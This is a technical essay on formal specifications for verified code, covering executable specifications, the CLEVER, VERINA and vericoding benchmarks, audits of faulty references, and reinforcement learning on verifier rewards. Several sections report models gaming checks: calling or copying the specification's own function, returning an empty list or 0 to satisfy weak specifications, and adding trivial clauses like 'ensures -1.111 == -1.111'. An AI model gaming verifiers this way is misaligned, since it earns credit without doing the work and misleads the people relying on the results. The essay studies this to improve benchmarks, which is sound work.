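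The index search shows how a restatement can pass this test. Suppose a writer sees a correct left-to-right scan and specifies the first matching index, although the user would accept any. If a bug then makes the scan start at position 1, skipping the first element, the writer may well notice that a search should cover the whole sequence and write the same specification as before. That specification passes because it doesn't reproduce the bug, but the condition about the first index still came from the code.

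A change to the code that isn't a bug would expose a restatement. For example, if the writer is given a correct scan that runs from right to left, the specification may now require the last index. To be useful, this criterion therefore has to include both bugs and different correct algorithms. It also tests the writer's behaviour rather than the finished text, so the writer has to produce the specification again, which is far easier to arrange with a language model than with a person.

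## When is an algorithm the right specification?

Some tasks are hard to describe except as a procedure, and for others a procedure is the clearest description anyone has found. Software researchers argued about this long before language models wrote specifications, but they framed it as whether a specification should be *executable*, meaning that a computer can run it to produce outputs.

### The dispute over executable specifications

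Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued against making specifications executable in *Specifications Are Not (Necessarily) Executable* (1989). Fuchs replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (1992), which summarized their case as four arguments. First, an executable language limits what a writer can express and brings in algorithmic detail. Second, running test cases is weaker than proving general properties. Third, an executable specification can narrow the choice of implementations, because programmers may copy its structure and because it may produce one result where several would be acceptable. Fourth, code is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against another program with different data structures.

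In one example, Hayes and Jones define the greatest common divisor as the largest number that divides both inputs, which is 6 for 12 and 18. This definition doesn't show how to find the number efficiently, and they thought that making it executable would complicate it.

Fuchs rewrote the definition of the greatest common divisor in a logic language, where a program consists of conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them. His version tries each D up to the first input, keeps the common divisors, and rejects any D for which a larger common divisor exists. It leaves the original definition unchanged and adds only the upper limit, which makes the search stop. The limit is valid because a number has no divisor larger than itself.

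Even adding a search limit to make the definition executable can introduce a bug if the inputs may include 0. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and 5 is 5, but a search that stops at 0 never reaches it.

Fuchs treats sorting in the same way. He specifies the output as an ordered permutation of the input, and the computer generates permutations until it finds an ordered one. This is far too slow for long lists, but it avoids the complaint about narrowing the choice of results. Given the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a), to be sorted by number, his program finds both correct orders. The complaint still applies to a function such as `InsertionSort`, which returns only one.

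An executable specification need not resemble any sensible implementation, and neither side of the dispute was defending one copied from a loop in the code. Fuchs thinks it a merit of his executable specifications that they introduce no new algorithms. He criticises another researcher's executable specification of the Hamming numbers, whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, because it generates and merges three streams of numbers.

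The main benefit Fuchs claims is that users can watch a specification run and object if it does the wrong thing. No formal method can compare a specification with wishes that nobody has formalised, so he wants every informal check available. His Hamming example shows how this might help. The output he prints for numbers up to 20 starts at 2, but 1 also satisfies the definition by Hayes and Jones, since it has no prime factors that could break the rule. Someone looking at the list can ask whether 1 belongs there, a question that is easy to miss when reading the formula.

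This benefit mostly disappears when the specification comes from the code. `MaxRec0` returns the same outputs as the faulty loop, so a user learns nothing more from running it than from running the loop. Fuchs values execution partly because it happens before the code exists. He also concedes that executability contributes little to verifying an implementation.

Andrew Gravell and Peter Henderson replied in 1996 with *Executing Formal Specifications Need Not Be Harmful*. Later tools for the specification languages Z and B let people write specifications without having to keep them executable, then run as much as a search can handle. In Dafny, Verus and Lean, a writer can choose whether to make each definition executable.

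### When the procedure is the definition

Fuchs points out that a specification can't be more abstract than the requirements. If the users need a particular algorithm, the specification has to contain it.

Checksums are a clear case where the algorithm is the right specification. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted 161 of the 164 programming tasks in an older benchmark, HumanEval, to Lean, and tried to write specifications that don't give away the code. They left out the task of computing an MD5 checksum because its specification would have had to describe the exact computation, and they could find no popular hashing library in Lean to refer to instead.

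MD5 turns a message of any length into a 128-bit checksum. The algorithm, published in RFC 1321, pads the message, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and mixes each block into four 32-bit words in 64 steps. A person who computes an MD5 checksum wants the same number that everyone else's software produces, and the algorithm is the only known way to specify that number. There is no useful relational alternative. One could require that it be hard to find two messages with the same checksum, but many functions might satisfy that requirement, and researchers showed in 2004 that MD5 doesn't.

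Encryption standards often contain procedures for the same reason. The US standard for the AES cipher, FIPS 197, gives the cipher as pseudocode, but any implementation that produces the same outputs conforms to it, however it computes them. Fast AES software often combines several steps into lookup tables. A proof that the tables give the same results as the pseudocode is useful because the equivalence is not obvious.

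If the code instead follows the standard line by line, the proof may be almost as trivial as the reflexivity proof for counting array elements. It still shows that the code conforms to the standard, provided someone transcribed the specification from the standard rather than from the code.

That proviso is easy to violate without noticing. MD5 reads the bytes of each word starting with the least significant. If a language model writes both the code and the specification with the opposite order, the proof will succeed even though every checksum is wrong. RFC 1321 lists the correct checksums of seven short strings. The specification is executable, so running either it or the code on one of those strings would reveal the mistake.

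Thakur and colleagues give a simpler example, contrasting two specifications for Fibonacci numbers. One requires the code's result for n + 2 to be the sum of its results for n and n + 1, which they say leaks the implementation. The other defines a relation by three rules: 0 is related to 0, 1 is related to 1, and if n is related to f₁ and n + 1 to f₂, then n + 2 is related to f₁ + f₂. Lean can't evaluate this relation directly, and they present it as free of leakage. But it contains the same recurrence, and a programmer can read the algorithm off it just as easily. This seems hard to avoid, because the recurrence defines the Fibonacci numbers. A closed formula involving the square root of 5 also exists, but few readers would find it a clearer statement of the task.

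Avoiding the procedure can make a specification worse. Another task in the benchmark is to evaluate an arithmetic expression such as 2 + 3 × 4 − 5. Thakur and colleagues first show a procedure that does the multiplications and divisions, then the additions and subtractions, and gets 9. To avoid giving away the code, they replace it with a relation built from inductive rules. As printed in the paper's appendix, one of these rules can split the expression at any operator, whatever its precedence. It can therefore group 2 + 3 before multiplying by 4, so the relation accepts 15 as well as 9. This makes the relation a weak specification of the intent, which the procedure expressed correctly.

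The same appendix has a longer Fibonacci specification, which requires a list of values that obey the recurrence. It joins separate conditions for n = 0, n = 1 and n ≥ 2 with "or". Each condition is automatically true for any n it doesn't cover, so at least one always holds, and the specification accepts every result. The appendix uses it only to illustrate leakage, but a two-line recursion would have made this mistake less likely.

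### Slow models for fast code

A recursive definition can also serve as the specification of code that is too complicated to check by reading. Dafny has a construct for this called "function by method":

```dafny
function Fib(n: nat): nat {
  if n < 2 then n else Fib(n-1) + Fib(n-2)
} by method {
  var a, b := 0, 1;
  for i := 0 to n
    invariant a == Fib(i) && b == Fib(i+1)
  {
    a, b := b, a + b;
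  }
  return a;
}
```

Proofs about `Fib` use its recursive definition, while the compiled program runs a loop. Dafny checks that the definition and the loop return the same value for every n. Computing `Fib(40)` takes about 331 million calls with the recursive definition and 40 passes with the loop.

The proof would also work if both versions started with 2 and 1, which gives a different sequence, the Lucas numbers. The proof is informative because a reader can compare one line of recursion with a textbook definition.

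Cryptographic arithmetic has a much larger gap between the definition and the code. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a benchmark from a Lean project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library whose users include the messaging service Signal. The library works with numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such a number doesn't fit in one 64-bit word, so the usual 64-bit representation splits it into five pieces of about 51 bits. The pieces a₀ to a₄ represent the value

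a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄.

Multiplying two of these numbers takes 25 smaller products and a series of carries. The code multiplies any overflow beyond 255 bits by 19 and adds it back to the lowest bits, which works because 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by p.

The natural specification is one line long and requires the value of the result to equal the product of the two input values, modulo p. It doesn't mention pieces or carries. If a programmer had typed 18 instead of 19, the proof would fail.

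RFC 7748 also gives a procedure for the curve operations built on this arithmetic. Its pseudocode loops through the bits of a secret number k and computes a coordinate of k times a point on the curve. Unlike the steps of MD5, this procedure has a simpler definition behind it, which is adding k copies of the point together. Nobody could run that definition, because k is at least 2²⁵⁴, but a proof can still use it. Hayes and Jones's preference for specifications that nobody needs to run looks sensible here.

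#### Cedar

Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in a piece of software. Tan describes it as formally verified, with a Lean specification tested against the production code in Rust. The Lean specification is a working model of Cedar, and the proofs are about this model rather than the Rust code. Engineers compare the two by giving both the same randomly generated rules and requests and investigating any difference in the results. A bug in the Rust code could survive if no test reaches it.

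Fuchs thought it usually infeasible to check that an executable specification and an implementation produce exactly the same results. Cedar's random tests don't establish that either, but they compare a very large sample of results, which is possible only because the model is executable.

One proof about the Cedar model shows that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. The model computes its decision in nearly the same way, so the proof mainly guards against slips and later changes. Cedar also has a validator that looks for mistakes in rules before anyone uses them. The team proved that if the validator accepts a set of rules, running them can't cause certain kinds of type error. This result is more informative because it relates two parts of the model that do different jobs, and a mismatch between them would make the proof fail.

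#### seL4

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has specifications at more than one level. The abstract specification describes the effect of each kernel operation but leaves some choices open. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some thread that is ready to run, or idle. An executable specification, which the team derived from a working prototype written in Haskell, picks the thread by priority from a set of queues. The C code implements this selection with pointers and low-level data structures.

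Proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant, show that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do. Further proofs show that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one does. Because the programmers wrote the C code from the Haskell prototype, the first set of proofs alone would have some of the weakness of comparing two copies. The second set compares the design with an abstract description that contains no queues.

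The abstract specification could still be wrong about what users need from a kernel, so the seL4 team separately proved security properties of it, for instance that a program can't change another program's memory without permission. Because of the refinement proofs, these properties also hold for the C code. All this takes a lot of work, and Thakur and colleagues cite more than 20 person-years for developing seL4.

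### What makes an algorithmic specification informative

These examples suggest that an algorithm is a useful specification when it comes from a source other than the code, when it is simpler than the code, or when somebody has proved separate properties of it. Not every good example meets all three conditions. MD5's specification is no simpler than a plain implementation, and no proved property shows that it is the right function, but it is informative because it comes from RFC 1321.

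An independent source is only useful if it is transcribed accurately, which can be hard even for experts. Tan mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a recent mathematical result in Lean. A team of mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem. Most ordinary code has no published standard to transcribe, only a request in English. Even a specification writer who never sees the code can misread that request in the same way as the programmer, as with the two identical versions of `MaxRec0`.

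Simplicity can partly make up for a poor source, as with the formula R = J − I, which Gordon and Collavizza derived entirely from code. Simplicity helps only if the specification is much simpler than the code and somebody reads it. `MaxRec0` is no simpler than its loop, and a reader would have to think of an array of negative numbers to notice the problem in either.

Separate properties can rescue a specification that fails on both counts, as the lemma in the Verus guide does for the minimum of two numbers. The choice of properties matters, as the two recursive functions for the maximum of an array show:

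| Property of the result | True of `MaxRec` | True of `MaxRec0` |
|---|---|---|
| It is at least every element | yes | yes |
| It never falls when the function processes more elements | yes | yes |
| It equals some element | yes | no |
| It is never negative | no | yes |

Proving only the first two properties would give someone confidence in both functions, including the faulty one, but the third property exposes the bug. The first and third together are the intent-level postcondition for `Max`, so proving both makes `MaxRec` equally trustworthy.

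The last property is the most worrying, because it is provable only for the faulty function. A language model that looks at `MaxRec0` and suggests properties to prove could easily suggest that the result is never negative. The proof would succeed, and the bug would appear in the code, the specification and a theorem about the specification. The properties can catch the bug only if they come from the request for the largest element, as the specification should have.

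## How do benchmarks keep the specification from giving away the code, and does it work?

In a benchmark for verified code, a language model usually gets a reference specification and must write code and a proof that the code satisfies it. If the specification contains the algorithm, the model can copy it and get credit without solving the problem. To prevent this, some benchmark designers rewrite their specifications so that they can't be run, and others stop the code from calling the specifications.

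### Specifications that Lean cannot run

CLEVER, the Lean benchmark with the two Fibonacci specifications, has 161 tasks, each with two stages. In the first, a model reads an English description, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. In the second, the model writes code and proves that it satisfies the reference. Thakur and colleagues wrote each reference by hand, spending 25 minutes on average and another 15 reviewing each other's work.

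To prevent copying, they make the reference specifications "non-computable", meaning that Lean can't evaluate or simplify them through computation alone, typically because the specifications contain quantifiers or inductively defined relations. They call a specification computable if it is an executable function or a condition that Lean can decide by running it. This use of "non-computable" is looser than Lean's keyword `noncomputable`, and a task with a non-computable specification can still have an easy program. They say that using non-computable specifications throughout eliminates leakage.

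The Fibonacci relation shows how much protection this gives. Here it is with shorter names, followed by a program:

```lean
inductive Fib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | base0 : Fib 0 0
  | base1 : Fib 1 1
  | step : ∀ n f₁ f₂, Fib n f₁ → Fib (n+1) f₂ → Fib (n+2) (f₁ + f₂)

def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n+2 => fib n + fib (n+1)
```

Code can't call `Fib` to get the answer, because `Fib n r` states a relation between two numbers and doesn't compute one from the other. Reflexivity alone can't complete the proof either, because showing that each n is related to `fib n` takes induction. But the recurrence is still easy to read off the specification, so Gloeckle and colleagues call CLEVER's mitigation incomplete in their paper on WybeCoder.

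A model has done this on a harder variant. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, including CLEVER's. One CLEVER task asks for a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four, and its reference specification is an inductive relation with four starting values and one step rule. GPT-5 wrote a program that keeps four consecutive values and, at each step, drops the oldest and appends the sum of all four. It then proved by induction that all four values satisfy the relation, using the relation's own step rule for the newest one. The program is more efficient than a literal transcription, which would recompute the same values repeatedly, but its recurrence came straight from the specification.

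So a non-computable specification can rule out the one-line proof and still reveal the algorithm. Such specifications were still an obstacle in 2025, when GPT-5 solved only 3.7% of CLEVER's tasks in the same experiment, with five attempts at each.

### The palindrome task

CLEVER's other showcase is problem 72 of HumanEval. The function takes a list q and a number w, and should return true exactly when q is a palindrome and its elements add up to at most w. Write P for "q is a palindrome" and S for "the sum is at most w". The computable specification is

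result ↔ (P ∧ S)

and the non-computable one that replaces it is

(result → P) ∧ (result → S) ∧ (¬P → ¬result) ∧ (¬S → ¬result).

The third condition is the contrapositive of the first, so the two are logically equivalent, and the fourth repeats the second in the same way. The whole specification therefore says only that if the result is true, P and S both hold. Nothing ever requires the result to be true:

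| P | S | Right answer | Accepted by the first version | Accepted by the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | true, false |
| yes | no | false | false | false |
| no | yes | false | false | false |
| no | no | false | false | false |

For q = [3, 2, 3] and w = 9 the right answer is true, but the second version also accepts false. A function that always returns false satisfies it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, which audits CLEVER, lists problem 72 as faulty for this reason, with the note "false always satisfies", and CLEVER's authors accepted the finding. Problem 72 is one of only four tasks for which the benchmark's files include a complete correctness proof. The proof did not reveal the fault because correct code also satisfies a weak specification.

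The obvious repair, adding the missing condition that P and S together imply a true result, makes the specification logically equivalent to the first version, which it was meant to replace.

It is also unclear in what sense the second version is non-computable. Thakur and colleagues show GPT-4o copying P ∧ S from the first version into its code, which works because Lean can evaluate both conditions. The second version combines the same conditions using "if" and "not", which Lean can also evaluate.

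Their evidence that the change works is a second GPT-4o program. Given the new specification, GPT-4o tested for a palindrome by comparing the list with its reverse. The proof failed because GPT-4o's choice of test required a further argument connecting it with the definition of a palindrome. The code copied earlier would also satisfy the new specification, since "true exactly when P and S hold" implies all four conditions. One pair of outputs can't show that the new wording prevented copying.

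### Hiding the algorithm from the reader

Hiding an algorithm from a model can also hide the intent from people. The task in Problem 53 is to add two integers, x and y. Its reference specification requires that the result minus x minus y equal 0, which Thakur and colleagues describe as deliberate obfuscation. Problem 53 was the only task that any system in their evaluation solved from start to finish. In the published solution, the model's specification requires the result to equal x + y, and its code returns x + y. CLEVER accepts this specification because it is equivalent to the reference, and Lean's automation for algebra can prove the equivalence. The model's specification states the task more clearly than the reference does, even though it is identical to the code.

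A worked example in CLEVER's prompts goes further. It specifies the magnitude of an integer, which most people would define as x when x is at least 0 and −x otherwise. The reference instead places five conditions on the code f:

- f(x) is at least 0.
- f(−x) = f(x).
- f(x) = 0 exactly when x = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then f(−x) + f(x) = 2x.
- If x ≤ 0, then f(−x) + f(x) = −2x.

To find out what f(5) should be, a reader has to combine the second condition with the fourth, get 2f(5) = 10, and divide by 2. The specification is correct and relational in form, but the reader has to solve equations to learn what it requires. That defeats much of the purpose of having a specification that a person can compare with the request.

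### VERINA and the shared fold

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark of 189 tasks from translated Dafny problems and student coursework. They too wanted to prevent trivial solutions, and say they wrote every specification so that it "cannot be directly used to solve the coding problem". At least two of them reviewed each task.

Their showcase task meets that standard. The task is to remove the element at index k from an array, and the reference code is a single library call. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with everything before k unchanged and everything after it shifted by one place. None of these requirements is itself a program, and a reader can check each one against an example.

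`CountLessThan`, the array-counting task whose proof reduces to reflexivity, is also from VERINA. In the version that Gloeckle and colleagues print, the postcondition requires that the result minus the fold is 0 and that the fold minus the result is 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the first condition means that the result is at most the fold, and the second means that it is at least the fold, which makes the two equal. This wording makes the equation look less like a program, as the subtraction does in CLEVER's problem 53, but the fold can still be copied from the postcondition.

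Gloeckle and colleagues call this kind of leakage common in VERINA, though they give no count. VERINA's tests couldn't have caught it, because they check that a specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, and a specification that contains the program does both.

Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on both benchmarks in Lean. Between them, the models solved 25.4% of VERINA's tasks and 8.1% of CLEVER's. This is consistent with VERINA being easier to copy from, but the benchmarks also differ in their problems and the quality of their references, so leakage may explain little of the gap.

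### Blocking calls to the specification

Dafny and Verus offer a more direct defence because they have specification functions that running code can't call. Bursuc and colleagues use these functions to "partly mitigate" leakage, but they expect models to get at least the general idea of an implementation from a specification, and they leave it to specification writers to prevent this.

One of their tasks, adding two numbers stored as lists of bits, appears in all three languages. The specification uses a function, `str2int`, that converts a list of bits to an integer, and requires the converted result to equal the sum of the converted inputs. Code can call `str2int` in Lean, where it is an ordinary definition, but not in Dafny or Verus. Calling it hardly helps here, because a program that converts both inputs and adds them still has to turn the sum back into bits, and the specification doesn't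 show how.

Other tasks have no such gap. The paper also prints two nearly identical Dafny tasks that count the multiples of a number within a range. Both define the count with a plain `function`, which Dafny compiles, and both require the method to return the value of that function. For the second task this body should be enough:

```dafny
{ count := CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x); }
```

The only other requirement is that the count not be negative, which the function's postcondition already guarantees. Bursuc and colleagues print these tasks to illustrate near-duplicates, so the tasks don't show how often the benchmark leaves a function callable.

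By default, Verus prevents executable code from calling specification functions, but a macro called `exec_spec` provides a way around this. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for translating English into Verus specifications, describes how the macro compiles specification functions into executable code, which makes them easier to test. The macro has two versions, and the verified one also generates a proof that the compiled code matches the specification. If a benchmark's designers use the macro for testing and leave it in the task, a model can call the compiled copy and, with the verified version, use the generated proof.

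### Leaving the specification alone and restricting the code

Gloeckle and colleagues translated VERINA and CLEVER into Velvet, a language inside Lean for programs with loops and changing variables. They chose not to hide anything and kept specifications that contain functional programs, but they require the code to be *imperative*, meaning that it must compute its result with loops and assignments.

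Velvet doesn't stop a model from writing a functional solution and wrapping it in a `return` statement, because any ordinary Lean function can run inside a Velvet program. The researchers call this *functional leakage*, and it can happen even when the specification gives nothing away. They therefore put detailed rules in the prompt and had a language model judge whether each program obeyed them. The rules allow functional operations on the program's critical path only if they take constant time. Loop invariants may use them freely, because invariants exist only for the proof.

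For `CountLessThan`, the rule stops a model from pasting the specification as its code. The model now has to write a loop with a counter. Lean no longer compares an expression with itself, and the proof needs an induction. But the model can still take the algorithm from the specification, because the loop is a line-by-line translation of the fold. It can also use the fold in the standard invariant for checking a loop against a recursion, which is that the counter equals the fold over the elements seen so far.

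GPT-5 succeeded on 75.1% of VERINA before the researchers added the judge and 51.9% after. Their manual review found that the remaining programs were properly imperative. The drop is about 44 of the 189 tasks, which would be an alarming amount of copying if copying explained all of it.

The 23-point drop probably doesn't show how many of GPT-5's solutions relied on the specification, because adding the judge changed several things at once. The judge rejects code pasted from the specification, but it also rejects functional solutions that GPT-5 worked out for itself. Imperative solutions also take more work to prove, since the model has to find loop invariants, and GPT-5 may have failed some tasks only for that reason, after solving them before without copying the specification. The judge also accepts a loop translated from a leaked fold, so some of the remaining successes may depend on leakage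 too. The drop is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of solutions that relied on the specification. A cleaner experiment would allow the same kinds of code throughout and compare leaking specifications with relational ones for the same tasks.

In the same paper, Gloeckle and colleagues question a much higher score, the 96.8% on VERINA that Harmonic reported for its Lean prover Aristotle in December 2025. They say that without a control for leakage and access to the solutions, nobody can tell how far the score reflects progress in writing code. They do not show that Aristotle copied anything. They also mention that Harmonic proved 23 of VERINA's reference implementations incorrect, so at least part of that work concerned code that came with the benchmark. A prover given the code has no opportunity to copy the algorithm from the specification, but the proof may still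 be easy if the code and the specification share an expression.

### Half the references were wrong

The strongest evidence about CLEVER's approach comes from the 2026 audit *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Alessandro Sosso, Akhil Arora and Bas Spitters gave every CLEVER task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably erroneous. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all.

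Many of the mistakes are slips in logical notation. In 15 references, a condition that should limit when a requirement applies has become part of the requirement. For example, a task about remainders needs "if the modulus is positive, then ...", but its reference has "the modulus is positive, and ...", which no program can satisfy when the modulus is 0. Another 12 references lack parentheses and so mean something other than what their writers intended. Faulty "for all", "there exists" and "or" clauses bring the audit's count of references with incorrectly combined conditions to 39.

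One specification, for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, requires the result to be in order and says that x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The empty list satisfies this for any input, because both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x. When Bursuc and colleagues ran this task, a model submitted code that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. A specification that sorted the input and removed duplicates would have given away the code, but it would have rejected the model's submission.

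In the auditors' preliminary experiments, automated provers found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries but in only 6 of VERINA's 189. This is some evidence that hiding the algorithm caused the errors, but the two benchmarks also had different authors and different tasks. The counts also include bugs in the reference code, and the provers clearly missed some of VERINA's faults, since Gloeckle and colleagues report that several models each proved 12 of its specifications impossible to satisfy.

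The audit also contains evidence against that conclusion. In one run, the auditors told Claude to prefer relational formulations, and it wrote specifications that they counted as valid for 157 of the 161 tasks. The agents judged validity themselves, and the auditors then inspected Claude's work. So relational specifications don't have to be full of errors, but they may be easier to get wrong without noticing. A writer can run an executable specification on a few inputs and see a wrong answer. To test a relational one, the writer has to think of a wrong output and check whether the specification rejects it, and the designers of problem 72 evidently didn't try "always false".

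These errors also distort CLEVER's scores. Across all its runs, Claude produced a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Some of the other references were wrong, and 13 were based on a different but defensible reading of the English. The equivalence test can also pass when it shouldn't. Two specifications count as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy will pass. Claude proved two such equivalences.

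Even so, the agents did far better than the original systems. Claude met CLEVER's full criterion on up to 59 tasks, compared with at most 1 in the original evaluation. The newer agents had better models, tools for searching Lean's libraries, and at least an hour for each attempt instead of ten minutes for the whole task, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. On the 78 tasks with a sound reference and no other defect, Claude proved its code correct for 70 and GPT-5.4 for 72, so the non-computable specifications did not stop either agent on most of these tasks.

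A benchmark like CLEVER can't do much to hide the algorithm. HumanEval's problems and their Python solutions have been public since 2021, and CLEVER's own files include solutions in Python and Rust. A model given "return the sorted unique elements" can already write the code. The wording of the specification can at most make the model prove something less trivial than that an expression equals itself. It did that for these short functions, but it also meant that half of the proofs would have been about the wrong specification.

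## What does training reward when the specification can contain the answer?

A model that copies from the specification gets a benchmark score it didn't earn, and when it does this in training, the copying can also change the model. Reinforcement learning has a model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A verifier is an appealing source of scores because it is automatic and covers every input, but if copying the specification is the easiest way to get a program verified, training makes copying more common.

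### A reward for code that verifies

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on feedback from Dafny. The tasks were programming problems from the vericoding benchmark, 618 for training and 265 held out for evaluation. Each prompt contained an English description, a specification, sometimes helper functions, and an empty body for the model to fill in. The reward had three stages:

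| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Builds, verifies and passes the anti-cheating check | 1.0 |
| Builds and passes the check, but doesn't verify | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The anti-cheating check compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring whitespace. It also rejected `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything, and `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off.

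Average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By the end of the run, it had fallen to 0.539 while the training reward had reached 0.752, which Tan reads as a sign of overfitting. Programs that build but don't verify earn 0.1, so an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the answers verified. Before training, at most 2.2% did.

### The farm-area task

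One of the held-out tasks asks for the body of `solve`. Here it is without the precondition that the method and the function share, which is that the farm's dimensions are valid:

```dafny
method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
  ensures result >= 0

function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}
```

The trained model filled in the body with a call to the specification's own function:

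```dafny
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

This is specification leakage, and it earns the full reward. It passes the anti-cheating check because the model left every clause unchanged and used no escape hatch. The call also meets Tan's definition of "strict success", which requires an unchanged specification and no forbidden constructs.

Making the function `ghost` would achieve little here, because the model could just copy `a * b - a - b + 1`, and a programmer working from the English would also end up with a one-line formula. The task can't show whether the model can derive the formula from the English, because the prompt contains both.

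The training method can strengthen this habit even though the reward doesn't favour copying as such. For each task the model writes eight answers, and the method compares each answer's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that on a harder task with a leaked helper, one answer calls the helper and verifies, five attempt an algorithm and build without verifying, and two don't build. The mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The answer that calls the helper gets an advantage of about +2.6, the five attempts get −0.3 each, and the two that don't build get −0.6 each. A working algorithm would have scored as well as the helper call, but it also needs loop invariants, so it succeeds less often. Once all eight answers call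 the helper, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the task has no further effect on the model.

How much of the 0.581 came from copying is unknown. Tan's diagnosis rests on five held-out prompts whose answers the training software logged at every checkpoint. The verified answers were usually short, often a direct call to a helper, and their text became nearly fixed over the run. This is consistent with copying, but easy tasks can also produce short answers. Another of the five, about packing cowbells, has a weak specification that requires only a non-negative result, and the model returned 0. Tan calls the analysis "diagnostic rather than exhaustive". Measuring the rate of copying would require checking all 265 held-out answers and counting those that call or copy something from the postcondition.

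### Filtering the tasks

To address this, Tan filtered the tasks and left the verifier unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on three scales: how faithfully the specification matches the English, how much of the solution it leaks, and how difficult the task is. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that scored well enough on all three, deliberately allowing a little leakage.

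The 1,185 rejected tasks, about half the total, can't be read as a leakage rate because the filter removed several faults at once. The cowbell task could fail on faithfulness alone, and the farm-area task on either leakage or difficulty. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the first run's source survived (29%), compared with 58% of the rest. This suggests the first run used an unusually poor set of tasks, but the survival rates don't show what was wrong with them.

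A second run of the 7B model on the filtered tasks went much worse. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The model could have averaged 0.097 without verifying anything if 97% of its programs had built.

Tan interprets the lower numbers as a stricter signal that tracks real verification ability more closely. I expect this is partly right, given the farm-area and cowbell answers, but the gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure the leaked helper's effect. The second run also used deliberately harder tasks from eight sources instead of one, and required a different answer format. Testing the first run's model on matched tasks, with and without the leaked helper, would isolate that effect.

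A later run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and let it try each task up to four times with Dafny's error messages. By the end, the model verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4%. A penalty of −0.5 applied to changing the specification or bypassing verification, but still not to calling a helper. Each failed attempt also multiplied the reward for success by 0.75. On any leaky task that got through the filter, a call that works immediately would earn 1, while an original algorithm that needs two repairs would earn 0.56.

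### Rewards for writing specifications

Some training asks the model for the specification instead of the code, which creates a risk that the specification will just restate the code. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a Dafny program without annotations and asked for the same program with a specification and loop invariants. The prompt has no English description of the task, so apart from the names in the program, the code is the only source for the specification.

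The reference specifications came from code too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them for a collection of about 20,000 programs, mostly translated from Python, and the researchers kept the programs that Dafny could verify. If a translated program had a bug, a specification that contradicted it would have failed verification.

Two of the rewards check that the output compiles and that the code satisfies it. With only these, the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add ones like `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. Yan and colleagues therefore added a *subset reward*, which compares the generated specification (GEN) with the reference (REF). Dafny has to prove two implications:

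1. REF's precondition implies GEN's precondition.
2. When REF's precondition holds, GEN's postcondition implies REF's postcondition.

So the generated specification must allow at least the same inputs and promise at least as much about the output. The effect on the 14B model was considerable:

| Training | Code satisfies the specification | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
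| Reinforcement learning without the subset reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Trivial specifications nearly disappeared among the failures of a 3B model trained with the subset reward. Yan and colleagues found 4 in 115 failures, along with 60 weak specifications and 51 that Dafny couldn't verify.

The subset reward favors stronger specifications, though, and a restatement of the code is as strong as a specification of that code can be. One of the paper's showcase results is for a method that multiplies each input by `if selective then k else 4.0`. The trained model's postcondition requires each output to equal the input times `(if selective then k else 4.0)`. Yan and colleagues present this as novel, which they define as adding something to all the postconditions in 128 answers from the model before reinforcement learning. It may well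 be new to the model, but every part of it is in the code, so it would still require 4.0 if the programmer had meant 0.4.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the comparison with a reference by tests. They run the given code on concrete inputs and have a language model propose wrong outputs. For a maximum method and the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the code returns 5, and the altered outputs include 3, 14 and 100. A precise specification should reject all three. The total reward is the sum of four parts:

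| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| It compiles | 0.15 |
| It verifies | 0.30 |
| Its specification rejects altered outputs | 0.50 × the fraction rejected |

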